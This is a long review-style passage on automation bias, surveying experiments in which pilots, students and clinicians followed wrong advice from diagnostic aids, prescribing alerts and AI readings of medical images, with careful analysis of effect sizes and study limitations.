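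Students followed the wrong diagnosis about equally often with all three versions, whereas in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment the command display did more harm than the status display. The student groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. All three versions also gave the same diagnosis, so a student who accepted it made the mistake before the extra help mattered.

The students had mostly checked thoroughly up to then. On average they opened 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share didn't fall over time. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which looks like the sensible use of attention that Moray and Inagaki had in mind. They also skipped more when checking was harder, which in the formula means a higher *c* and a less worthwhile check. They completed 97.6% of the steps when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they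 also had to adjust the system and watch what happened.

### Looking but not seeing

Skipped checks don't fully explain the errors. Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check it, and in each case those readings together contradicted the aid.

Students who caught the error spent longer on readings that didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who followed the diagnosis moved through them at their usual pace. This led Manzey and colleagues to suspect that the second group had looked at the evidence without taking it in.

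To test this, they ran a second experiment with 88 students, all using the most automated version. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the student had checked and what the readings had been. Eleven students had followed the diagnosis. Six had not checked everything. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but couldn't give a clear reason for following it. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four had trouble recalling the necessary readings.

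In the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed wrong advice had opened all the information that contradicted it. The evidence that they failed to take it in is weaker, because it depends on reading times and the answers of five people. Three of the five said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much too low. They may simply have been inattentive, or the aid's diagnosis may have shaped what they saw or what they remembered a moment later, as may have happened to the pilots who recalled signs of a fire that were not there.

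On either account, the result is difficult to reconcile with the view that people who follow a wrong aid are just using their attention sensibly. A student who skips a check at least saves time, but one who opens every reading without taking it in uses nearly all of that time and still has no protection against an error. This is also a problem for anyone who audits decisions by looking at which records a person opened, since these students would appear to have checked everything.

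### Meeting a failure

The second 2012 experiment also tested whether students become more careful after seeing the aid make a mistake. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could be wrong. It then misdiagnosed the first fault for half of them. The aid gave the final wrong diagnosis after either five or 20 correct ones.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
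|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing the aid fail once affected students' checking far more than the warning alone had. In the groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen a failure later opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. As the aid kept being right, the students who had seen it fail slowly regained their stated trust in it, but they didn't go back to checking less. This is another reason not to use people's stated trust in an aid to judge how carefully they monitor it.

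The kind of failure people experience matters, though. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people use the life-support aid. During training, some experienced faults for which it gave no alarm, while the others only heard that it might fail. The first group later watched more closely for missed alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and followed wrong ones just as readily. Overall, 75% of the participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. People seem to learn that an aid can fail in the way they have seen, not that it is fallible in general. Training that demonstrates only one kind of failure could therefore leave people unprepared for others.

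These experiments can't show how long the lesson lasts. The last test came at most about two hours after the first failure, and an operator may go months without seeing another.

### The combined account

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 paper *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* combined complacency and automation bias in one model. In this model, a person's tendency to rely on automation depends on their attitudes, their current state, and how reliable and consistent the automation has been. When other tasks compete for attention, this tendency draws attention away from the information that would reveal an error. The person may not look at it, or may look without processing it properly. They then understand the situation less well, but this has no visible effect until the automation fails and they miss the problem or follow the wrong advice.

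The model also has two feedback loops. Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, they have a little more reason to skip the next one, a process other researchers have called "learned carelessness". Noticing a failure makes them check more.

Some of these steps have good experimental support. The 1993 experiments showed that competing tasks matter, recordings of air traffic controllers' eye movements linked missed conflicts to where they looked, and the life-support experiments showed that people become more careful after experiencing a failure. Asking students what they had seen also partly answers Dekker's charge of circularity, because it measured their grasp of the situation separately from the mistake.

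Learned carelessness has much less support. In the second 2012 experiment, students' trust rose as the aid kept being right, but they didn't check less, and those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than those who had seen five. Manzey and colleagues point out that the loop may take months to develop, in which case a laboratory session would miss it. For now, learned carelessness is a plausible conjecture. The role of personality is also uncertain, since people's attitudes to automation have been only modestly linked to how they monitor it.

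The model does little to explain why a student would see that the readings contradicted the aid and follow the aid anyway. Only one student in the second experiment did this, but the readings were unambiguous and the participants were well trained. When the evidence is harder to interpret, more people may take it in and still defer to the aid.

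## Computer advice in medicine before deep learning, 2003–2018

Medical evidence is often harder to interpret than the readings in a simulated space capsule, and by 2003 doctors were getting computer advice on much of it. Electrocardiographs, which trace the heart's electrical activity, printed a suggested diagnosis with the tracing. Mammography software marked suspicious spots on the films. Prescribing systems alerted doctors who ordered a drug that looked unsafe for the patient. Doctors could also search online reference services for an answer in the middle of a case, though these services didn't make recommendations for particular patients.

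These tools came before medicine widely adopted deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples. Their error rates shouldn't be applied to current AI, though how doctors responded to their mistakes may have changed less.

### Wrong readings of heart tracings

Tsai and colleagues (2003) had 30 physicians interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs) with or without the computer's reading. On tracings that the computer had misread, the physicians were wrong 93 times out of 180 with its reading and 78 times out of 180 without it. Kate Goddard reports these figures in her City University London thesis, with a margin of error that just includes no effect. The tracings were hard even without the computer's reading, so its mistakes can account for only about 15 of the 93 errors.

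A wrong computer reading of an ECG can also change the treatment doctors recommend. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), Southern and Arnsten gave 105 doctors in training a short case history and an ECG. Of the 56 who also saw a wrong computer reading, 17 recommended urgent revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Of the 49 who saw no computer reading, 5 recommended it.

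In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published the first systematic review of automation bias to concentrate on health care. They started with nearly 14,000 papers and kept 74 relevant studies, about 30 of them in health care. Only four, including the two experiments above, compared wrong advice with no advice and were similar enough to combine. In the combined results, clinicians made the wrong decision 26% more often with wrong advice than with none (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). In the raw totals, they were wrong 54% of the time with wrong advice and 42% without advice.

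That 26% covers only cases in which the advice was wrong, and Goddard found that most studies reported better overall performance with an aid. The figure also comes from a narrow set of four experiments. Three were about ECGs, and in the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in electronic or handwritten drug orders, which barely counts as advice. Southern and Arnsten's experiment is counted as 210 decisions by 105 doctors, so each doctor seems to count twice, which makes the pooled result look more precise than it is.

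Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in these four experiments, compared with more than 50 in Skitka's flying task. Her students rarely erred when they worked alone, whereas the clinicians were wrong in 42% of cases even without advice, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

Experiments like these can't show what happens to patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports on 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom ECG software had diagnosed with one of these abnormal heart rhythms. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors didn't correct the error in 36 of those cases, and 12 patients were wrongly given anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. The study didn't include doctors reading the same tracings unaided, so some of the 36 mistakes might have happened without the software.

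### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In a large British trial, Taylor and colleagues had 50 readers judge 180 sets of mammograms both with and without detection software. They found no significant change in how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled. But the software missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show how readers behaved when it failed.

Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together a set of 60 cases in which the software failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, leaving nine unmarked and marking the other 11 only in the wrong place. Twenty readers judged the cases with the software, and 19 others later judged them without it.

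| Films | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% (within chance) |
| Healthy, unmarked | 94% | 88% |
| Healthy, falsely marked | 92% | 87% (within chance) |

The first two rows are strong evidence of omission errors, but the table has no evidence of commission errors. If false marks had led readers to recall healthy women, readers using the software would have done worse on the last row, but they did slightly better.

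Readers without the software recalled more women in every category, including those whose cancers it had marked correctly, so they may have been more willing to recall people in general. If that explains the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers, it would also explain about nine of the 25 points on unmarked cancers, leaving about 16 attributable to the software. If correct marks helped readers at all, the underlying difference between the groups was larger than nine points, and the software accounts for fewer than 16.

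Some of the cancers were probably invisible. Alberdi and colleagues classed six of the 30 cancers as undetectable after six experienced readers examined the films knowing where each cancer was. Excluding those six cancers, readers caught 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it. At least two of the experienced readers could not see certain cancers even with a magnifying glass, including the cancers of two patients whom nobody using the software had recalled. Six unaided readers had recalled one of these patients and four had recalled the other, presumably because of a harmless spot elsewhere on the films.

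Few readers seem to have noticed how poorly the software performed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, eight thought the cases were no harder than those in the original trial, and five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

### The same readers with and without the software

The original trial is better evidence on the size of the effect, because the same people read every case both ways in random order. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) analysed 2,889 of the trial's paper reports, on which readers had drawn each spot they noticed and rated how suspicious it was. For cancers that were not obvious, the software made readers 2.0 percentage points more likely to judge a cancer suspicious when it marked the cancer correctly, and 3.7 points less likely when it did not. This harm was far smaller than in the 2004 study, which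 had different readers in each group and cancers chosen because the software had failed on them.

The reports also contain the trial's best evidence of commission errors. Readers were 4.9 percentage points more likely to judge a harmless spot suspicious when the software had marked it. But all these films were of women who had cancer, and the false marks did not visibly change whom readers recalled. The number of recalls based only on harmless spots was 196 both with and without the software.

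Povyakalo and colleagues found that the software's effect also varied between readers, which the trial's average did not show. They scored each reader by the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. The software raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 lower-scoring readers, but lowered detection of the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points among the six highest-scoring readers.

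The loss among the best readers is less certain than the figure suggests. It is based on only six readers, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects lay. They also identified the best readers from the sessions without the software, where some had probably scored well by luck that would not carry over to the other sessions. They think this luck made little difference, because the scores were only weakly related to how many cancers a reader caught.

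The 2008 analysis avoided the problem by scoring readers on both sets of sessions. The best readers still missed more moderately difficult cancers with the software, even when the marks were correct. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the marks distracted these readers, or that the many false marks had taught them to discount marks on doubtful spots. Neither explanation is complacency in the usual sense. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue more generally that people too readily blame complacency for what are often complicated judgements under uncertainty, which depend on the case, the person's skill and the design of the aid.

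### Did the software improve screening?

Early studies of the software in routine screening had conflicting results. The 2008 paper cites studies that found significantly more cancers with it, including one of 12,860 patients by Freer and Ulissey (2001), and studies that found a negligible effect, including one by Gur and colleagues (2004).

Patient Care Online's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes* describes a much larger American study, in which Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined more than 429,000 mammograms. They found that radiologists gave significantly more false positives and ordered 20% more biopsies after their centres introduced the software. According to the magazine Diagnostic Imaging, most radiologists rejected these findings and criticised the study's design, though prominent ones agreed that misuse of the software was a worry.

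A smaller test shows how software can help find more cancers and still not be worth using. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers found after a negative screening. With the software, they identified cancer in 42.1% of readings instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer instead of 16.9%.

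In ordinary screening, nearly all the women are healthy. If five in every 1,000 had cancer and the same percentages applied, the software would lead to one more cancer found and about 140 more false alarms for every 2,000 women screened. The films were unusually difficult, so the real numbers would differ, but the additional false alarms would still far outnumber the additional cancers found.

These results differ from the British ones, in which the software did not increase false recalls. Readers in different countries may have used the software differently, or may already have had different habits about whom to recall.

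### Searches that spoiled right answers

Reference services had a clearer average benefit. Westbrook (2005), one of the studies in Goddard's review, tested clinicians before and after they searched an online system. The share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although in 7% of cases a clinician changed a right answer to a wrong one. The rate of such changes was 11% in a similar study by McKibbon (2006), and 6% and 8% in two studies of programs that suggest diagnoses.

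Only 29% of the answers were right to begin with, and clinicians changed 7% of all answers from right to wrong, so they lost nearly a quarter of the right ones. Since 50% were right at the end, they must have changed another 28% of all answers from wrong to right, four times as many as they changed from right to wrong.

Goddard left these studies out of the pooled estimate because they had no control group that answered the questions a second time without searching. People often change their minds on a second look. In the British mammography trial, readers gave a different recall decision in the two sessions about 28% of the time, although the software made no significant difference on average. The 7% and 11% are therefore upper limits on how many right answers became wrong because of the searches. Because nobody planted wrong information, some clinicians may also have misread a correct reference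 rather than trusted a wrong one.

### Prescribing alerts and cognitive load

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, by David Lyell, Farah Magrabi, Enrico Coiera and colleagues, included the missing baseline of prescribing without alerts. In the study, 120 students in the last two years of medical school prescribed for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list included one dangerous prescription. The system gave no alerts for three patients, flagged the dangerous prescription for another three, and missed it for the remaining three, flagging a safe drug instead. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them in the built-in drug reference.

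| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented more missed dangers than wrong ones caused. If we count only missed dangers, the medical students would have been better off with any system that caught more than about 41% of dangerous prescriptions. In Skitka's task, the aid had to be right about 80% of the time to be worth using. The students missed half the errors when they worked alone, so even a poor system could have helped them. But this calculation leaves out the safe drugs they withheld because of false alerts, and it holds only if they would rely on a bad system as much as on a good one.

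The experiment can't show what a missing alert does by itself, because every time the system missed a danger it also gave a false alert. A student who had just dealt with one alert may have felt that the patient's list had been checked.

The researchers varied the difficulty by including three drugs in some cases and eight in others, with more medical details to compare. They also interrupted some of the short cases with a dose calculation. Neither change affected how much students relied on the alerts. When the alerts were wrong, students missed 79.2% of the dangers in short cases, 79.3% in interrupted ones and 75.0% in long ones. In an experiment by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, which the paper cites, general practitioners were no more likely to follow wrong advice on difficult questions.

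In a 2018 analysis of the same experiment, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera measured cognitive load and found that the long cases were significantly more demanding for students, although the researchers had at first suspected that these cases were not hard enough. So greater load, at least within this range, did not increase the students' reliance on the alerts.

Students who made omission errors by missing the dangerous prescription had experienced significantly lower cognitive load than those who caught it, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The most likely explanation is that checking takes effort, so students who skipped it experienced less load. In that case, low load resulted from poor checking rather than causing it. This doesn't contradict the cockpit finding that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, because the students had only one task apart from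 the brief interruptions.

A third paper on the experiment, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), supports this explanation. Among students who used the drug reference, those without alerts spent 34% of their time in it, compared with 18.2% when the alerts were correct and 26.6% when they were wrong. Students who spent a smaller share of their time checking made more errors. The share was also smaller on long cases than on short ones, 19.5% against 33.6%. Given how long the cases typically took, students spent roughly a minute checking in both, but the long cases had eight drugs and the short ones three.

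Of the students who opened the page that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% still withheld the safe drug. With wrong alerts, 46% missed the dangerous prescription despite opening the page they needed, much like the engineering students who opened every reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis. But with no alerts, 35% still missed the prescription after opening the page, so much of this failure to take in evidence has nothing to do with automation.

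On real wards, too, clinicians follow a screen despite contrary evidence. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a nurse who noticed that the screen of a drug-dispensing cabinet disagreed with the patient's medication record and followed the screen. The patient was supposed to get Dilantin, for seizures, but received diltiazem, a heart drug, and by morning had dangerously low blood pressure and a slow pulse.

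### Alert fatigue

The medical students also overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of cases, often because the patient took the drug regularly or needed it for some condition. They evidently had trouble telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

They met only a handful of alerts, whereas a hospital doctor may see them all day. Alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts because they are frequent and seldom matter, is a form of under-reliance. Doctors can ignore a system's warnings and still trust it to catch their mistakes without contradiction, because an alert and the absence of one are separate pieces of evidence, and one can be much more reliable than the other.

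Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous. The system flags 18 of them, along with 182 safe ones. Only 9% of the alerts are worth acting on, so a doctor who dismisses one is usually right. Of the 800 prescriptions without an alert, only two are dangerous, so a doctor who assumes one is safe is right 99.75% of the time. Each habit is understandable, but a doctor with both lets all 20 dangerous prescriptions through.

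Goddard cites Dixon's (2006) distinction between compliance and reliance, which fits this case. Compliance is how people respond when an aid signals a problem, and reliance is how they behave when it signals that all is well. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and the doctor in the example has too little compliance and too much reliance.

*Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* cites a study of 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital, in which software flagged 58 of 100 heart attacks of one kind and raised no false alarms. A doctor using that software should take its warnings very seriously but find little reassurance when it gives none. A doctor who also uses a prescribing system full of false alerts would need to respond to the two in opposite ways.

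Alert fatigue probably also makes practising doctors respond less strongly to alerts than the students in the prescribing experiment did. Doctors who dismiss most alerts will withhold fewer safe drugs because of false ones, but they will also benefit less from correct ones than the students, who benefited greatly. Dismissing alerts does not protect doctors when the system misses a danger, unless they have also kept checking for themselves.

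## Physicians and wrong AI readings of images and patient data, 2019–2026

Unlike the older mammography software, deep learning systems can supply a conclusion, such as a category or a diagnosis. In the icing experiment, wrong information did the most harm when the display gave pilots instructions, so there was reason to worry that a wrong conclusion would mislead radiologists.

### Advice on the screen from the start

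In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing and categorising breast-imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that was presented as an AI's but had been planted by the researchers. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which established the supposed AI's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal, gives the size of each group.

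| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers is one of the largest effects in this field, but it doesn't measure harm, because the researchers did not compare these results with reading without the AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy above the readers' unaided level, which would account for part of the drop.

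The effect of experience was clearest when the supposed AI suggested too high a category. Inexperienced radiologists followed these suggestions significantly more than either of the other groups did. In a clinic, too high a category would tend to cause unnecessary tests, while too low a category could leave a cancer untreated.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of 2,760 decisions, each about one breast, includes a rough baseline. Radiologists were right 61% of the time when they had not consulted the AI and 65% when they had. The AI's suggestions were correct for about 73% of the breasts. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. Compared with the 61% baseline, their accuracy was 17 points higher with correct suggestions and 33 points lower with wrong ones. Because correct suggestions were much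 more common, radiologists were slightly more accurate overall when they consulted the AI.

But the 61% is an average over easy and hard mammograms. If the AI tended to fail on the hard ones, radiologists would have done worse on those even without it, and the loss due to the AI is smaller than 33 points. Radiologists who disagreed with the AI were also wrong 70% of the time.

### The same advice from a person

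Whether advice comes from a machine or a person may not matter much. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such films but have less training in reading them. Each physician got correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but some physicians read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

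Labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to anyone's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, yet they relied on it just as much. This is some evidence against the idea that computers carry special authority, and it agrees with Skitka's pencil-and-paper study, in which students had no overall preference for the computer. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to defer to advice, whatever its source.

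Of the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both of the cases with wrong advice, and 28% diagnosed both correctly. The figures for the other physicians were 42% and 17%. Radiologists were therefore wrong in about half of these cases and the other physicians in about 62%.

Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who failed both cases "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show that susceptibility is a trait. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being misled in each case, a quarter would fail both and a quarter would pass both, which is close to what happened. None of the personal characteristics measured predicted who failed both cases.

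### When the physician judges first

In these experiments, physicians had the advice before they reached a conclusion. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) reversed the order in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 skin lesions by placing a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant". The AI's reading appeared only after this first judgment, and the dermatologists could then move the slider again. They knew that the AI was right about 80% of the time. The researchers had made it wrong about five randomly chosen lesions.

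| First judgement | AI's reading | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |

With AI advice, the dermatologists' accuracy rose only from about 64% to 65%, although adopting the AI's answer every time would have given them 79%. They changed 82 correct judgements after wrong advice but kept 1,245 wrong judgements despite correct advice, so under-reliance accounted for far more errors than over-reliance.

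Wrong advice made 14% of the dermatologists' initially correct judgements incorrect, while right advice corrected only 10% of their initially incorrect ones. The scoring probably explains why they seem to have followed wrong advice more often. For a malignant lesion, only a slider position above 60 counted as correct, so a dermatologist who moved from 65 to 58 went from correct to incorrect, while one who moved from 20 to 58 was still scored as incorrect. Measured by how far they moved the slider, the dermatologists followed right advice slightly more than wrong advice.

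General practitioners (GPs) behaved very differently with a fictitious AI for skin lesions. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a survey of 50 GPs, correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but only about 10% disagreed with the AI when it was wrong. GPs who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice. Expertise is the most obvious explanation for the contrast between the two studies, but it may not account for all of it, because the lesions and the scoring also differed.

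Pathologists came somewhere in between. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates with an AI's figure beside each image. These estimates matter because some genetic tests give misleading results if a sample contains too little tumour. The threshold was 25% for the test the researchers had in mind.

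This was a real AI that was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially off on the others, partly because some came from different collections from the one it was trained on. It still improved the estimates. The average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with ten seconds per image.

To count cases of automation bias, the researchers checked which side of the 25% line each estimate fell on. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), a pathologist who had been correct alone moved to the wrong side with the AI. In 29, a pathologist moved from the wrong side to the correct one when the AI's figure was correct. The average estimate still got closer to the truth, which is possible because an estimate can improve by ten points without crossing the line, while a two-point change can be enough to cross it. The difference between 38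 and 29 could easily be due to chance.

The 7% is probably too high as a measure of the AI's influence because, as with the online searches, some of the 38 might have changed on a second look anyway.

This happened equally often with and without time pressure, in 19 cases each. But the spoiled estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under the time limit, compared with 19.4 without it. Pathologists also moved further towards the AI's figure when they were hurried, which fits the finding from cockpit experiments that busy people rely more on automation.

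### Holding to a wrong label

All these physicians had to decide whether to believe the AI without learning how their earlier cases had turned out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether seeing the outcomes of cases would correct a false belief. They used a survey platform to recruit people who said they were practising doctors. After exclusions, 105 took part in one experiment and 118 in another.

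Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as much less sensitive. For each patient, the participant chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. Both groups actually responded identically to the drug.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | True for both |
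|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug works:** patients given it | 89% | 56% | |
| Rated effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Drug useless:** patients given it | 78% | 37% | |
| Rated effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Doctors gave it less often to patients labelled less sensitive because of that label. As a result, about 17 in every 100 of these patients failed to recover but would have recovered if doctors had treated them like the others. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, but doctors still rated it moderately effective.

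It is hard to tell whether the doctors ignored the evidence. In the first experiment, a typical participant treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In groups that small, recovery rates would differ by more than 14 points about a third of the time by chance, so many doctors probably saw nothing that clearly contradicted the label. The second experiment is stronger evidence of poor learning, because chance can't easily make a useless drug look as good as the doctors' ratings implied. But people are known to overrate useless treatments when most patients get better anyway, and no group judged the drug without an AI's labels, so we can attribute only the difference between the two labels to the supposed AI.

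Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about an invented disease, nobody had told them that the system was experimental, and they are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. In the first experiment, the pattern in which doctors gave the drug did not vary significantly with how reliable they thought the AI was or how much they liked AI in general.

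Explicit feedback didn't solve the problem either. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, recruited 59 people who reported being nurses and nine who reported being physicians. Each participant read 21 short cases and accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each one. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. After every case, participants won or lost points and learned whether the recommendation had been correct.

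The participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and 84% of the right ones (568 of 680), so they could often tell the two apart. They made the correct choice in 66% of cases, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, but evidently often accepted advice they trusted less.

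This was a small pilot, and most nurses don't usually diagnose patients from a paragraph of text. The researchers didn't ask the nurses for a diagnosis without the AI, so it is unknown how many of the 374 mistakes came from deferring to it and how many came from cases the nurses could not have solved.

### Whether explanations help

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether physicians can spot an AI model's bad reasoning when they are shown how it reached its conclusion. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 572 clinicians in 13 US states took part, and each saw nine descriptions of hospital patients. Some predictions came from a standard AI model and others from one deliberately given a systematic bias. The explanations highlighted the parts of the image the model relied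 on.

With a standard model and its explanations, diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points. Biased models seriously lowered accuracy, and their explanations did not reverse the drop. e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the researchers' university, reports that the explanations pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the explanation had good reason to discard the prediction. It seems many either did not understand it or did not think the feature mattered.

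Explanations add little even when the AI is mostly right. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the system also highlighted the regions behind its prediction. The gain from highlighting was not statistically significant, and it could have come from looking at the scans again, because the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

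Part of the trouble is that most of these explanations are approximations that a separate method computes after the prediction, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. They don't reproduce what happened inside the model, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Such an explanation can make a system more persuasive without helping anyone tell when it is wrong. However, these experiments mostly tested highlighted images. A statement such as "this model has never seen patients under 18" might work better because a clinician can check it against the patient's age.

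### Why the rates differ

The published rates run from 7% to about 90%, but they don't all measure the same thing. The 7% for pathologists is a share of all their aided estimates, including those where the AI was right. By that measure, the dermatologists' rate would be 1.5% instead of 14%. The GPs' figure of about 90% is the share who failed to reject wrong advice, including any who would have made the same mistake without it.

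A fairer comparison is how often people gave a wrong answer when the AI was wrong. The table adds a British experiment that Sánchez reports, in which ten screening readers judged 60 mammography examinations with and without AI prompts. The figures from that experiment are for cancers the AI missed.

| Study and group | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong on the same cases without AI |
|---|---|---|
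| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 80% | Not measured |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | 55% | Not measured |
| Gaube and colleagues, radiologists | 50% | Not measured |
| Gaube and colleagues, other physicians | 62% | Not measured |
| Choudhury and colleagues, mostly nurses | 50% | Not measured |
| Küper and colleagues, dermatologists | 56% | 49% |
| British screening readers | 61% | 29% |

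By this measure, the dermatologists who "relied little on AI" were wrong about as often as the very experienced radiologists supposedly misled by it. We know the dermatologists would have been wrong in 49% of these cases without AI, but the radiologists' unaided error rate is unknown and could be similar or much lower. Only the British readers had both a high error rate and a good unaided score, so their result is the clearest evidence of harm in the table, though it comes from ten people and a set of films with an unusually large number of AI errors.

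Some of the remaining variation probably comes from whether physicians judge a case before or after they see the AI's advice. A dermatologist who has already recorded a judgment on the slider has a view to defend, whereas a radiologist who sees the AI's category next to the image may never form an independent one. Judging first seems to protect people from wrong advice, but it can also lead them to reject good advice, as the dermatologists did. This is an inference across studies, because no experiment here tested the same task in both orders.

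The share of planted errors explains less than one would expect, given that frequent errors should make people suspicious of a system. The nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though the system was wrong more than half the time and feedback after each case showed them this. The early cases may have mattered, because the first four recommendations were all correct. The radiologists who rated mammograms also began with a run of correct suggestions.

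Simulated AI systems may mislead people more or less than real ones do. A real AI tends to fail on difficult images, and physicians may find many of those difficult too, so a wrong AI reading can lower their accuracy less. When researchers plant an error in an easy case, physicians' accuracy can fall further, but they also have a better chance of noticing the error. In the British experiment, however, unaided readers found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed.

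Experience fairly consistently helps physicians resist wrong advice. More experienced radiologists resisted wrong categories better, radiologists resisted wrong X-ray advice better than other physicians, and pathologists with more years in the field gave the AI's figure less weight. Experienced physicians may follow all advice less, rather than being better at telling good advice from bad. More experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI, but those with more than five years of experience gained about as little accuracy from it (1.1 points) as those with less (0.7 points).

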